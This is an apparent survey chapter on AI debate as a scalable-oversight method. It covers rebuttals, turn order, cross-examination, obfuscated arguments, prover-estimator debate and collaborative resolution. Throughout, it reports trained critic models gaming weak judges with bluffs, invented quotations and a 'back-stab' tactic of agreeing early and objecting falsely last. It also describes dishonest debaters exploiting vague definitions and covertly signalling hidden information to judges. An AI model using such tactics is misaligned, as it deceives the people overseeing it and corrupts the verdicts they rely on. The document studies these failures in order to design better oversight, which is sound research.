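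### Training with a weakened judge

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a judge that cannot solve the problems itself needs more debate. They used the weakened version of their standard judge, which had no private reasoning and gave only short verdicts. They trained models in three formats: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal by the proposer. Rebuttals had the same word limit as critiques, and the proposer received the same kind of reward for its solution and its rebuttal.

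With the weakened judge, the longest format (solution, critique and rebuttal) did best and the solution alone did worst, both in how long the judge's verdicts stayed reliable and in the proposer's accuracy on new problems. Adding the rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and only a critique. This happened even though solutions got about a third of the practice instead of half, since training picked one of the speeches at random each time.

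The rebuttal gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues explain that one critique had already kept the judge's performance steady, so there was little for another speech to correct.

The rebuttal improved the judge's behaviour more than the debaters'. The critic's bluffs easily swayed the weakened judge when there was no rebuttal, but adding one made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics. But the critic kept bluffing, and the proposer responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The researchers call the result tentatively positive for extra turns, though they note that the speeches were not what they had hoped for.

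### Judge strength, optimisation and false objections

Judge strength alone does not explain when rebuttals help. The two judges of Kenton and colleagues fit the pattern that only weak judges need them, but the fixed models do not. Qwen3-4B was the weakest judge in the study by Elasky and colleagues, and rebuttals did not improve its results. On code, they made it more likely to accept solutions but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. It switched from rejecting to accepting in 104 cases and from accepting to rejecting in 28. Wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all verdicts, but wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

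Arcadia Alignment also let its judge reason before answering on the programming problems. If the extra rounds helped mainly because the judge was weak, this should have made them less useful. The results hardly changed, apart from higher accuracy when there was no critic.

Optimisation pressure does not explain everything either. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, even though training rewarded the critic for winning. In the experiments by Arcadia Alignment, ordinary critiques and rebuttals worked about as well as selected ones. Pressure on the proposer did matter there, because a critic can prevent judge hacking only if optimisation pushes the proposer towards it.

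The findings are easier to reconcile if rebuttals mainly serve to answer false objections. Rebuttals could then help only when such objections are common and the judge cannot dismiss them without help but can tell a good answer from a bad one.

| Experiment | False objections | Judge | Effect of a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues, code and logic | Rare in four of five pairings, since the critic may agree | From weak to fairly strong | None measurable |
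| Arcadia Alignment, programming and visual puzzles | Built in, since the prompt forbids the critic to concede | Weaker than the debaters | Higher proposer accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean proofs | Built in | Cannot run the proof checker | Lower proposer accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Common later in training | Works through the mathematics itself | None in preliminary runs |
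| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Common, with invented quotations | Easily swayed by a critique alone | Higher proposer accuracy |

Optimisation matters in this account because it can turn a critic that sometimes agrees into one that always attacks. Telling the critic never to concede has much the same effect without any training. But this explanation comes from comparing past experiments that also differ in models, tasks and prompts. A direct test would keep the solutions and judges the same and vary only whether the critic may agree and whether the proposer may reply.

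The measures differ too. Elasky and colleagues counted verdicts, while Arcadia Alignment used the judge's scores to choose among solutions to the same question. Suppose the judge gives a right solution 0.80 and a wrong one 0.85 after the critiques. It accepts both, and the proposer keeps the higher-scoring wrong one. If a rebuttal then raises the right solution to 0.90, neither verdict changes, but the proposer keeps the right one. Rebuttals could therefore help in training even if they don't improve individual verdicts.

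In the experiments by Arcadia Alignment and by Kenton and colleagues, adding a rebuttal also changed who spoke last, from the critic to the proposer. Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous rebuttal rounds, so neither side could answer the other's final speech. Some of the benefit found in the other two studies may come from giving the proposer the last word rather than from the extra round itself.

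## Speaking at once, speaking in turn and speaking last

A debater who speaks last can make a claim that nobody has a chance to answer. If both sides write their final speeches at the same time, neither has this advantage, but they can't reply to each other in that round.

### What each debater sees

Suppose Alice argues that a 30-tonne lorry may cross a bridge, Bob argues that it may not, and each gives two speeches. The table shows what each of them has read before writing.

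| Speech | Simultaneous turns | Sequential turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | Only the question | Only the question |
| Bob's first | Only the question | Alice's first |
| Alice's second | Both first speeches | Both first speeches |
| Bob's second | Both first speeches | Both first speeches and Alice's second |

In her second speech, Alice cites a letter that raised the weight limit in May. With sequential turns, Bob can reply that the letter is about a different bridge. With simultaneous turns, he finishes his speech before he sees hers, and the judge has to assess the letter without his help.

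If Alice speaks first in each of R rounds, Bob can answer all R of her speeches, but she can answer only R − 1 of his. If they speak simultaneously, each can answer all but the other's final speech.

The judge still reads the speeches in some order. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's speech always appeared before Bob's, even when they had written at the same time. Going second can therefore matter for three reasons:

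- Replying: Bob has read Alice's latest speech and can respond to it.
- The last word: Alice cannot answer Bob's final speech.
- Position on the page: the judge may favour whatever comes first, or whatever comes second, regardless of what it says.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of position by reversing the order in which the judge sees the speeches from a finished simultaneous debate. This doesn't work with sequential turns, because Bob would be answering things Alice had not yet said. The effect of replying is harder to separate from the effect of having the last word, because switching from simultaneous to sequential turns gives Bob both. An experimenter could separate them by letting Bob reply in every round and then having both sides write closing statements simultaneously.

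Debaters who see the other side's speech may still not reply to it. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three models discuss how news events would affect inflation. Models that saw speeches from the same round explicitly took a position on another model's view 3.8 percentage points more often than models that saw only the previous round, but the difference was not statistically significant. These were group discussions, and the study measured agreement instead of accuracy.

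### Why the last word might be an advantage

The argument for a last-mover advantage has three premises:

1. Nobody can answer a claim that first appears in the last speech.
2. The judge gives that claim as much weight as one that has survived a reply.
3. The last speaker loses nothing by making the claim, even if it is false.

If all three hold, a debater should save its most damaging claim for the end, whether or not it is true.

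When debaters speak in turn, the first premise follows from the rules. It does less harm when the judge can check the claim independently, for example by working through the algebra.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the judge. A careful judge might discount an objection because the critic had not raised it earlier. The two weakest judges that Elasky and colleagues tested were less careful and often just summarised the critic's view. But a judge that ignored all late claims would miss correct objections, such as the late counterexample that the gpt-oss judge dismissed.

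The third premise depends on how the developer rewards the critic. In the usual training setup, the critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the proposer loses. Suppose a solution is correct and the judge will certainly accept it if nobody objects. The critic then gets 0 for agreeing. If a false objection fools the judge one time in ten, the critic gets 0.1 on average for raising it. The critic therefore gains by objecting even if false objections rarely succeed.

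Instructions did not prevent this in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues. The critic they told to confirm correct solutions ended up as combative as one they asked for the strongest evidence against every solution.

### Conflicting results with fixed models

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential turns. They expected that sequential turns might benefit Bob, because he could rebut Alice's final argument but she could not rebut his. But judge accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, and they concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

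Kenton and colleagues also tested the effect of answer order. Khan and colleagues had found that model judges tend to favour either the first or the second answer, and had recommended judging every question in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. When Kenton and colleagues did this, average accuracy did not change significantly and the results varied slightly less. Their judges often favoured one position, and more strongly in debate than in consultancy or when answering alone. The researchers concluded that randomising the position of the right answer is enough.

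A year later, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a strong bias towards the second speaker. o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 145 questions without an agreed answer, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words.

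Each of the six pairings of models held 290 sequential debates. If speaking second made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and 163 wins (56%) would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The format affected some models' ratings more than others'. GPT-4o had an Elo rating of −60 in sequential debates and −35 in simultaneous ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating fell from −54 to −88. The two stronger models' ratings changed little between formats.

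### What could explain the difference

The two studies measured different things, so both results can be correct. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy, averaged over debates in which the right answer was equally likely to be in either position. Carro and colleagues counted wins by position. Suppose a judge is right in 75% of simultaneous debates. Suppose also that in sequential debates it is right 85% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 65% when the honest debater speaks first. Its average accuracy in sequential debates is still 75%, even though speaking second raises the honest debater's win rate by 20 points.

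In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, people judged debates about detective stories. In the 72 debates without deliberate manipulation, judges were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. A reader who saw only the average, about 54%, would miss this difference and might conclude only that the stories were hard. Across all the debates, including those with manipulated speeches, the corresponding figures were 63% and 41%.

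These judges favoured the first speaker, the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found. A general last-mover advantage can't explain both results. People may give more weight to the first account they read, while Claude 3.5 Haiku may give more to the last, but the studies also used different questions and debaters. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes a first-speaker bias in sequential discussions among models, so the preference isn't simply a difference between people and models.

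The design used by Carro and colleagues may also have exaggerated the effect. In their sequential debates, the first speaker chose its position and the second had to take the other one. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views the researchers had designed to conflict with the model's own. Models often switched sides to suit this judge, but the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play that character.

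When an opener switched sides, it argued for a position it had rejected when asked earlier and left its original preference to the second speaker. The study also found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, and that in sequential debates the judge picked the same position about 86% of the time on a given question, whichever models were debating. If the judge tended to share the models' original views, second speakers would have won more often even without an advantage from going second. The researchers balanced the models by rerunning each debate with the other model opening, but if both models chose the same position, that position went first both times.

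The type of question may matter too. A judge can partly check a mathematical answer but has nothing comparable to check when two duties conflict, so order and style can influence the verdict more. Carro and colleagues could not measure whether the bias led to wrong verdicts, because their questions had no right answers.

A better comparison would use questions with known answers and assign the positions at random. Researchers would then report accuracy separately for debates where the honest side spoke first and debates where it spoke second. In the meantime, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 study with human judges to avoid the bias they had found.

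### A critic that learned to wait

Unlike fixed models, trained models can learn to exploit the last word. In the parallel experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, for example, spurious objections fooled the judge.

The proposer and critic, both copies of Qwen3-30B, debated the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic assessed it. In the four-turn version, the proposer then gave a rebuttal and the critic made a final statement, so the critic spoke last in both versions. For comparison, the experimenters also trained one proposer against the judge without a critic and another on the correct answers.

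With the Llama judge, both debate versions led to higher proposer accuracy than training without a critic, but lower accuracy than training on the correct answers. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods gave similar results. That judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could help only a little.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct and then declared it incorrect in the final speech. The experimenters call this a "back-stab" strategy. It works because the proposer's only rebuttal comes after the critic has agreed, so the proposer has nothing to rebut.

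After the first 50 training steps of the four-turn version, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also came to reject more of them, but more gradually. The experimenters blame the critic's reward, which gave the critic no reason to be honest, as well as the advantage of speaking last.

The proposer was able to keep improving even as the judge got worse because the training algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between attempts mattered. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 10%. It now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still three times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. The proposer still does better by being right, although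 the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 20. If the critic won every debate, the gap would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

A developer who only wants good solutions might tolerate such a critic. But when accuracy is unknown, as it often is on real tasks, the judge's verdicts would mislead the developer about how well training was going. A critic that condemns every answer also doesn't help users decide which ones to distrust.

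The results come from a single random seed, and the experimenters worked more on the debate prompts than on those for training without a critic. They limited each piece of writing to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues consider this limit an artificial weakening but think it was necessary because the model could already solve most of the problems.

A judge can stay reliable even when one side has the last word. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, a critic with a word limit also spoke last, yet the judge stayed reliable for longer than it did without a critic. Their weakened judge was much easier to bluff. This fits the second premise, that the last word is most valuable when the judge cannot test the claims made in it.

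### Remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous final speeches | Neither side can tailor its last speech to the other's | Widely used, but not tested on a critic that has learned to wait |
| Proposer speaks last | The critic's objections can all receive an answer | Tested, with mixed results |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | A false objection can cost the critic something | Proposed; related measures did not help |
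| No new arguments at the end | A late claim no longer counts | Used in competitive debating; proposed for AI |
| Paying for another round | Either side can buy the chance to answer | Proposed |
| Judging in both orders | The judge's preference for a position partly cancels out | Tested, with no significant change in average accuracy |

Simultaneous final speeches are the simplest option. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with simultaneous turns throughout, and judge accuracy improved, but they did not train a sequential version for comparison. Their debaters also had assigned answers, so no critic could pretend to agree. With simultaneous closing statements, a critic could still save a false objection for its final speech, and the proposer would have to guess it.

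A proposer that speaks last can answer every objection, but its final speech goes unanswered. Arcadia Alignment and Kenton et al. tested final rebuttals, with mixed results. These tests do not isolate the effect of speaking last, because the rebuttals also added a speech.

#### Making false objections costly

The experimenters who trained the Qwen critic suggest a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose a false objection wins with probability q, someone exposes it with probability d, and the penalty is k. The critic then gains from it on average only if

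q > d × k

If the objection works 30% of the time and someone exposes it half the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.6 to deter the critic. The hard part is deciding which critiques are spurious. The proposer has a reason to say they all are, and if the same weak judge has to decide, it may punish true objections too. A high penalty could then stop the critic from raising real flaws.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the contest less one-sided by allowing draws or by using a critic that did not learn. Both methods did about as well as training without a critic, or worse, which the researchers took as evidence that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Freezing the critic prevents it from learning to wait until the last speech, but also from learning to find the flaws in a proposer that keeps changing.

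#### Rules from competitive debating

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, proposes borrowing rules from American policy debate, a competition between two teams of two. The affirmative team defends a proposal, much like the proposer in an AI debate, and the negative team attacks it. Each speaker first gives a "constructive" speech to build the team's case and later a shorter rebuttal. In high-school competitions, constructive speeches last eight minutes and rebuttals last five.

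Policy debate has two rules about the last word. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttals, and judges know to ignore any that appear. The speaking order also reverses halfway through:

| Part | Order of speeches |
|---|---|
| Constructives | Affirmative, negative, affirmative, negative |
| Rebuttals | Negative, affirmative, negative, affirmative |

The affirmative team speaks first and last, to make up for having to prove its case. In return, the negative team gives two speeches in a row in the middle. The next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of opposing speeches.

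A ban on new arguments would rule out the back-stab strategy, in which a critic calls a solution correct in its first speech and announces a flaw in its last. The judge would have to recognise which arguments are new, but it could do this by comparing the two speeches, which may be easier than checking the mathematics. However, the critic might learn to mention many vague doubts in its first speech and develop one of them in its last.

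A complete ban would also interfere with the kind of debate the theory describes. When two debaters narrow down a false count of primes, the critic can't dispute a number before the proposer has stated it. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now studies AI debate, suggests a more flexible rule in a comment on the post. Each side would lay out its full case at the start, and any later argument would have to respond directly to something new. Developers could train the judge to enforce this rule.

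Elasky nevertheless doubts that human formats have much more to offer. In theory, debate lets a judge deal with a tree of arguments too large for anyone to write out. If each side has to state its entire case at the start, debate can settle only questions in a class called MA, which resembles NP but also lets the judge use random numbers. A debate with many turns can settle the questions in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class.

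David Africa, another former debater, argues in the comments that competitions are more useful as a warning. Debaters learn to use buzzwords and talk very fast because judges reward it, with policy debaters reaching about 300 words per minute. Africa also points out that special roles and extra rules make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken the benefits of training a model against itself. The post's author accepts that competitions have flaws but would still like researchers to compare competition rules with simpler protocols.

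#### Paying for another round

Elasky also recommends recursion payments, an idea from a 2020 write-up by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Either debater can give up a little of its reward to extend the debate by a round. If Bob ends with an obvious falsehood, Alice can use the extra round to explain why it is wrong. If both want to continue, a random draw decides who gives up the reward.

Alice benefits from replying whenever the fee, as a fraction of the reward for a win, is less than the increase in her chance of winning. If Bob's claim has cut her chance to 30% and a reply would restore it to 90%, she should pay anything up to 0.6 of the reward. Bob then has less to gain from waiting, because he can no longer be sure that his claim will go unanswered. However, Alice has to pay the fee to answer Bob's lie, so a high fee would favour the dishonest side. If the fee is very low, neither side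 might want to end the debate.

#### Showing the judge both orders

Judging a debate in both orders corrects only for the effect of where each speech appears on the page. The speeches stay the same, so a debater keeps any advantage that came from writing last. Carro and colleagues swapped the speeches in their simultaneous debates but could not do so in the sequential ones, because the second speaker's replies would not have made sense before the speech they answered.

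Randomising the order takes less work than judging each debate in both orders, and may be enough when researchers only need an average. It may not be enough for training or individual decisions, because a wrong answer can still win a debate by being in the favoured position. Having the judge read the debate again in the opposite order would reveal some of these cases. If the verdict changes, either the order influenced the judge or the judge was too uncertain to give the same answer twice.

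## Long arguments, shifting definitions and selective framing

A dishonest debater can win without having the last word by leaving a key term vague and changing its meaning later, building an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw, or choosing true statements that give a misleading picture. Researchers have proposed changes to the debate format to counter all of these tactics, but most of their support comes from theory.

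### What failed in free-form debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people as debaters. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics question, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, which is a much stricter standard than beating a baseline.

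At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. This format did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer.

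The team then tried a stricter format. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, at the same time as the other, then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

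This format made it harder to change the subject, but it exposed a problem with vague wording. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits this into two claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and that there are two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the counts can be added, but the second one is wrong. The debater can wait for the objection and then choose the meaning that avoids it.

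Something similar happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but only as much as the ice and trapped air displaced together, so the tub does not overflow. The honest debater could try to explain the switch in meaning, but judges did not reliably follow such explanations. Judges also could not just rule against anyone who was vague, because honest debaters had too little space to define everything.

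### Questioning a copy of the debater

The team responded with cross-examination, which differs from the technique of the same name in the work on Debate Query Complexity. Each time a debater writes something, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters. The copy answers within the same limit, without seeing anything that happened after the original statement. The opponent can ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

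In the prime example, the honest debater asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks the total, and if it says no, the honest debater attacks the second count. If copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

It helps the judge here that the copy has seen less of the debate, although debaters can usually give better replies when they have seen more. A debater can pick a convenient definition only if it knows how its opponent will attack, so an answer given without that knowledge works as a commitment. The questioning also takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that matter.

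In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The debaters may argue about an intermediate result too large to describe to the judge. Copies of a debater can answer questions about any single bit of it, so the debater is committed to the whole result without having to write it out. This theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

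Unlike a language model, a person can't easily be copied, so in the human trials a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the earlier round and replay the debate with that answer fixed. This required good faith on both sides. The researchers also designed a version for pairs but had not tested it. One partner waits outside, then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. If the opponents can tell the two partners' answers apart, they win. A reader pointed out that a team about to lose could call for this test and have a 50% chance of winning by guessing.

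Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several debates, but they expected that someone might defeat it by mixing evasion and inconsistency. Cross-examination may also make training unstable, because a debater benefits from being consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium.

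### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination can force a debater to commit to an argument, but the opponent still has to find the mistake in it. In an obfuscated argument, neither side can find it, even if both know the conclusion is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. The critic knows that this is false for at least one range but has to guess which.

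A more general method uses logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two parts is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. With suitable choices, the debater can keep splitting each part in two, so that only one of a very large number of final statements is false.

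Rejecting long arguments would not solve the problem, because good arguments can also be long. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument says that it must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

The problem came up in the OpenAI trials when Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side had an argument based on the Bernoulli principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would then have been comparing two whole arguments instead of checking one small claim.

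Obfuscated arguments kept appearing when the trials continued in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters may naturally drift towards them in some settings.

### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires the critic to say which part of an argument is false. The critic (their "estimator") only gives probabilities, and the proposer (their "prover") has to find one that is wrong:

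1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim from the one the critic gave before, the proposer gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one.
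5. The proposer picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the payoff depends on how far the critic's probability was from that judgment.

Suppose the critic gave a claim a 30% probability and the proposer called this too low. If the critic's probabilities for the subclaims imply 80% for the original claim, the proposer gains in proportion to the difference, 0.5, and the critic loses the same amount. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest proposer can recover earlier losses once the critic contradicts itself or the human judge.

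Now suppose the proposer divides a false claim into ten parts, only one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic can say that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be the false one. Each part then has a 90% chance of being true, while the whole claim has no chance, as the critic said at the start. The proposer cannot tell whether 90% is too high or too low for any part it picks, so on average it gains nothing. If the critic had treated the parts as independent, its estimates would have implied a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance that the whole claim was true. The proposer could then have exploited the inconsistency between that figure and the critic's original estimate of zero.

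The guarantee has two halves. If the proposer knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a stable argument, it can earn an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever the critic does. Here d is the number of levels and ρ is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, or fragility. For any proposer, honest or not, there is also a critic that limits the proposer's average payoff to

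a/ρ^(d+1) + η

where a is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly and η is a margin that the critic can reduce with more computation. The proposer therefore does best by answering correctly.

An argument is stable if ρ is small. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the whole claim changes with probability at most ρε. Honest proposers need stable arguments because a dishonest critic can also say that one part is false without saying which. If a true claim depends on 99 parts, such a critic is completely wrong about the claim but off by only about one percentage point on each part. The protocol cannot distinguish this objection from a justified objection to an obfuscated argument, so a proposer with only a fragile argument may lose even when its claim is true.

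The theory's result that the critic needs little more computation than the proposer holds only if each claim has few parts. With q parts, the bound on the critic's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten parts. The incentive to be honest is also weak compared with the effect of chance in a single debate. At ρ = 4 with three levels, the honest proposer is guaranteed an average payoff of 1/256 but can gain or lose up to 1 in the last round alone. The original proof also contained an error in the definition of stability, which the 2026 version corrects.

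In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) suggest supporting a claim with many independent pieces of evidence, so that no single piece decides the matter. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge could tell that it is independent. In the comments, Irving adds that the two models must have similar abilities and knowledge, because a stronger proposer could hide flaws from the critic.

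Barnes objects in the same comments that the protocol does not solve the examples that first illustrated the problem. She wanted a way to tell good long arguments from obfuscated ones, not a safe way to reject both. She also doubts that the logical recipe works for every false claim and thinks the honest debaters in her trials might have done better with independent lines of evidence. Irving agrees that the question needs experiments and says most studies since then have been too small to detect obfuscation.

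### Checking parts according to their importance

The October 2026 protocol from Li and colleagues is simpler and covers the same class of questions. It lets the critic reject arguments that are too fragile. If the critic doesn't reject an argument, it picks one part of the argument at random and the debate continues with that part. This repeats until a person judges the last part.

The critic checks important parts more often. It gives each part a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. It uses the weights with the smallest sum that meet this condition, and that sum equals ρ. It then picks each part with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

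For example, suppose a claim requires a genuine document and the support of most of nine witnesses. The proposer says the document is genuine and all nine witnesses support the claim. A forged document would overturn the claim by itself, so the document has a weight of 1. Five witnesses would have to not support the claim to overturn it, so each witness has a weight of 1/5. The weights sum to 2.8, so the critic picks the document about 36% of the time and each witness about 7% of the time. If the claim is false, the critic has at least a 36% chance of picking a false part, whether the problem is the document or the witnesses.

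The critic can work this out without knowing which part is false or how the proposer tends to lie. Honest play is therefore each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question. In prover-estimator debate, the critic's best strategy depends on the proposer's, and the guarantee holds only on average. For this reason, Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train. But both sides must agree in advance how the parts combine, which is simple for a majority vote but often unclear for an argument in ordinary language.

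### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. The proposer and critic both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B and debated answers to questions about the QuALITY stories. Stronger models judged the final claims in place of a person. The critic learned from the stronger models' labels after every batch of debates, and the proposer learned from its rewards after every fifth batch.

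The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with a 3B model, all the critic's probabilities were close to 50%, and the proposer's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support. An 8B model took four days to train for 120 steps and did no better.

In their abstract, Guan and Hou conclude that the models learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The training data support only the second description, and even there the proposer's behaviour had barely changed from where it started. The researchers call the failure structural, but they also list small models, short debates and noisy labels among their limitations. They trained the critic on labels instead of the protocol's payoffs, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that very small models struggle to play this game, which is weak evidence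 about whether its incentives would work for stronger models.

### True statements that mislead

In the OpenAI trials, dishonest debaters often controlled how both sides approached a question. They broke the problem down wrongly and made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this argument than when they also presented their own. The team therefore had both sides build an argument and criticise the other's. In 2020, it also let debaters argue about which answer the claims in a round supported, so they could challenge the framing directly.

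Even if the verdict is right, the debate may influence the judge's views on other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer can win with accurate evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge wanted to know only about safety but may come away with a view about who is to blame.

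In their model, a debater tries to maximise

U = Φ + λΨ

while keeping its chance of winning above a set level. Φ is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Ψ is the amount of information, in bits, that the transcript gives the judge about some hidden fact Q, and λ is how much the debater cares about conveying it.

A search task shows how correct answers can carry such information. A program has to find any marked entry in a list where one half contains three times as many marked entries as the other. If the program searches at random, the entry it returns comes from the fuller half 75% of the time. A judge who had no idea which half was fuller gains about 0.19 bits from one correct answer. A program that can choose where to search can also deliberately signal to the judge by favouring one half, while still giving only correct answers.

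The main theorem applies to the 2023 protocol for judges who err at random. At each step, the proposer reports a probability, and the critic can object if it is too far from what people would say. Holland and colleagues consider a proposer that raises every report by a small amount Δ if Q is true and lowers it by Δ if Q is false. They prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d depends on how sensitive the computation is, the chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation itself gives a "yes". Meanwhile, the information about Q grows at least in proportion to

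h × min(1, Δ²T)

where T is the number of steps and h is the judge's initial uncertainty about Q. A bias too small to matter in any one step can therefore reveal a lot over a long debate. But the debate may have to be very long. In the least sensitive case the theorem covers, d is 150 and Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T does not reach 1 until there are about 5.8 million steps.

The theorem is about slightly inaccurate numbers within the protocol's tolerance, so it does not measure the effect of wording or of choosing among true facts. It measures what a judge could learn from the transcript, not what the judge would believe. A person might never notice the signal, although another model reading the transcript might.

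As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic object when the reports lean in one direction over the last W steps. An honest proposer with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a constant bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins less than 1% of the time. A window of 1,024 steps would catch biases down to 1/(32d), half the limit in the main theorem, but the judge must check the whole window instead of a single step. The researchers say the rule limits only the strategy they studied. For example, a proposer could still send a signal by pushing odd-numbered steps up and even-numbered steps down, which would keep the average near zero.

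### Resolving disagreements together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models work together to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to defeat each other. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads it and gives the verdict.

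The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The table shows accuracy averaged over three question sets and two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Models | Judge alone | Better model alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Joint resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
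| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

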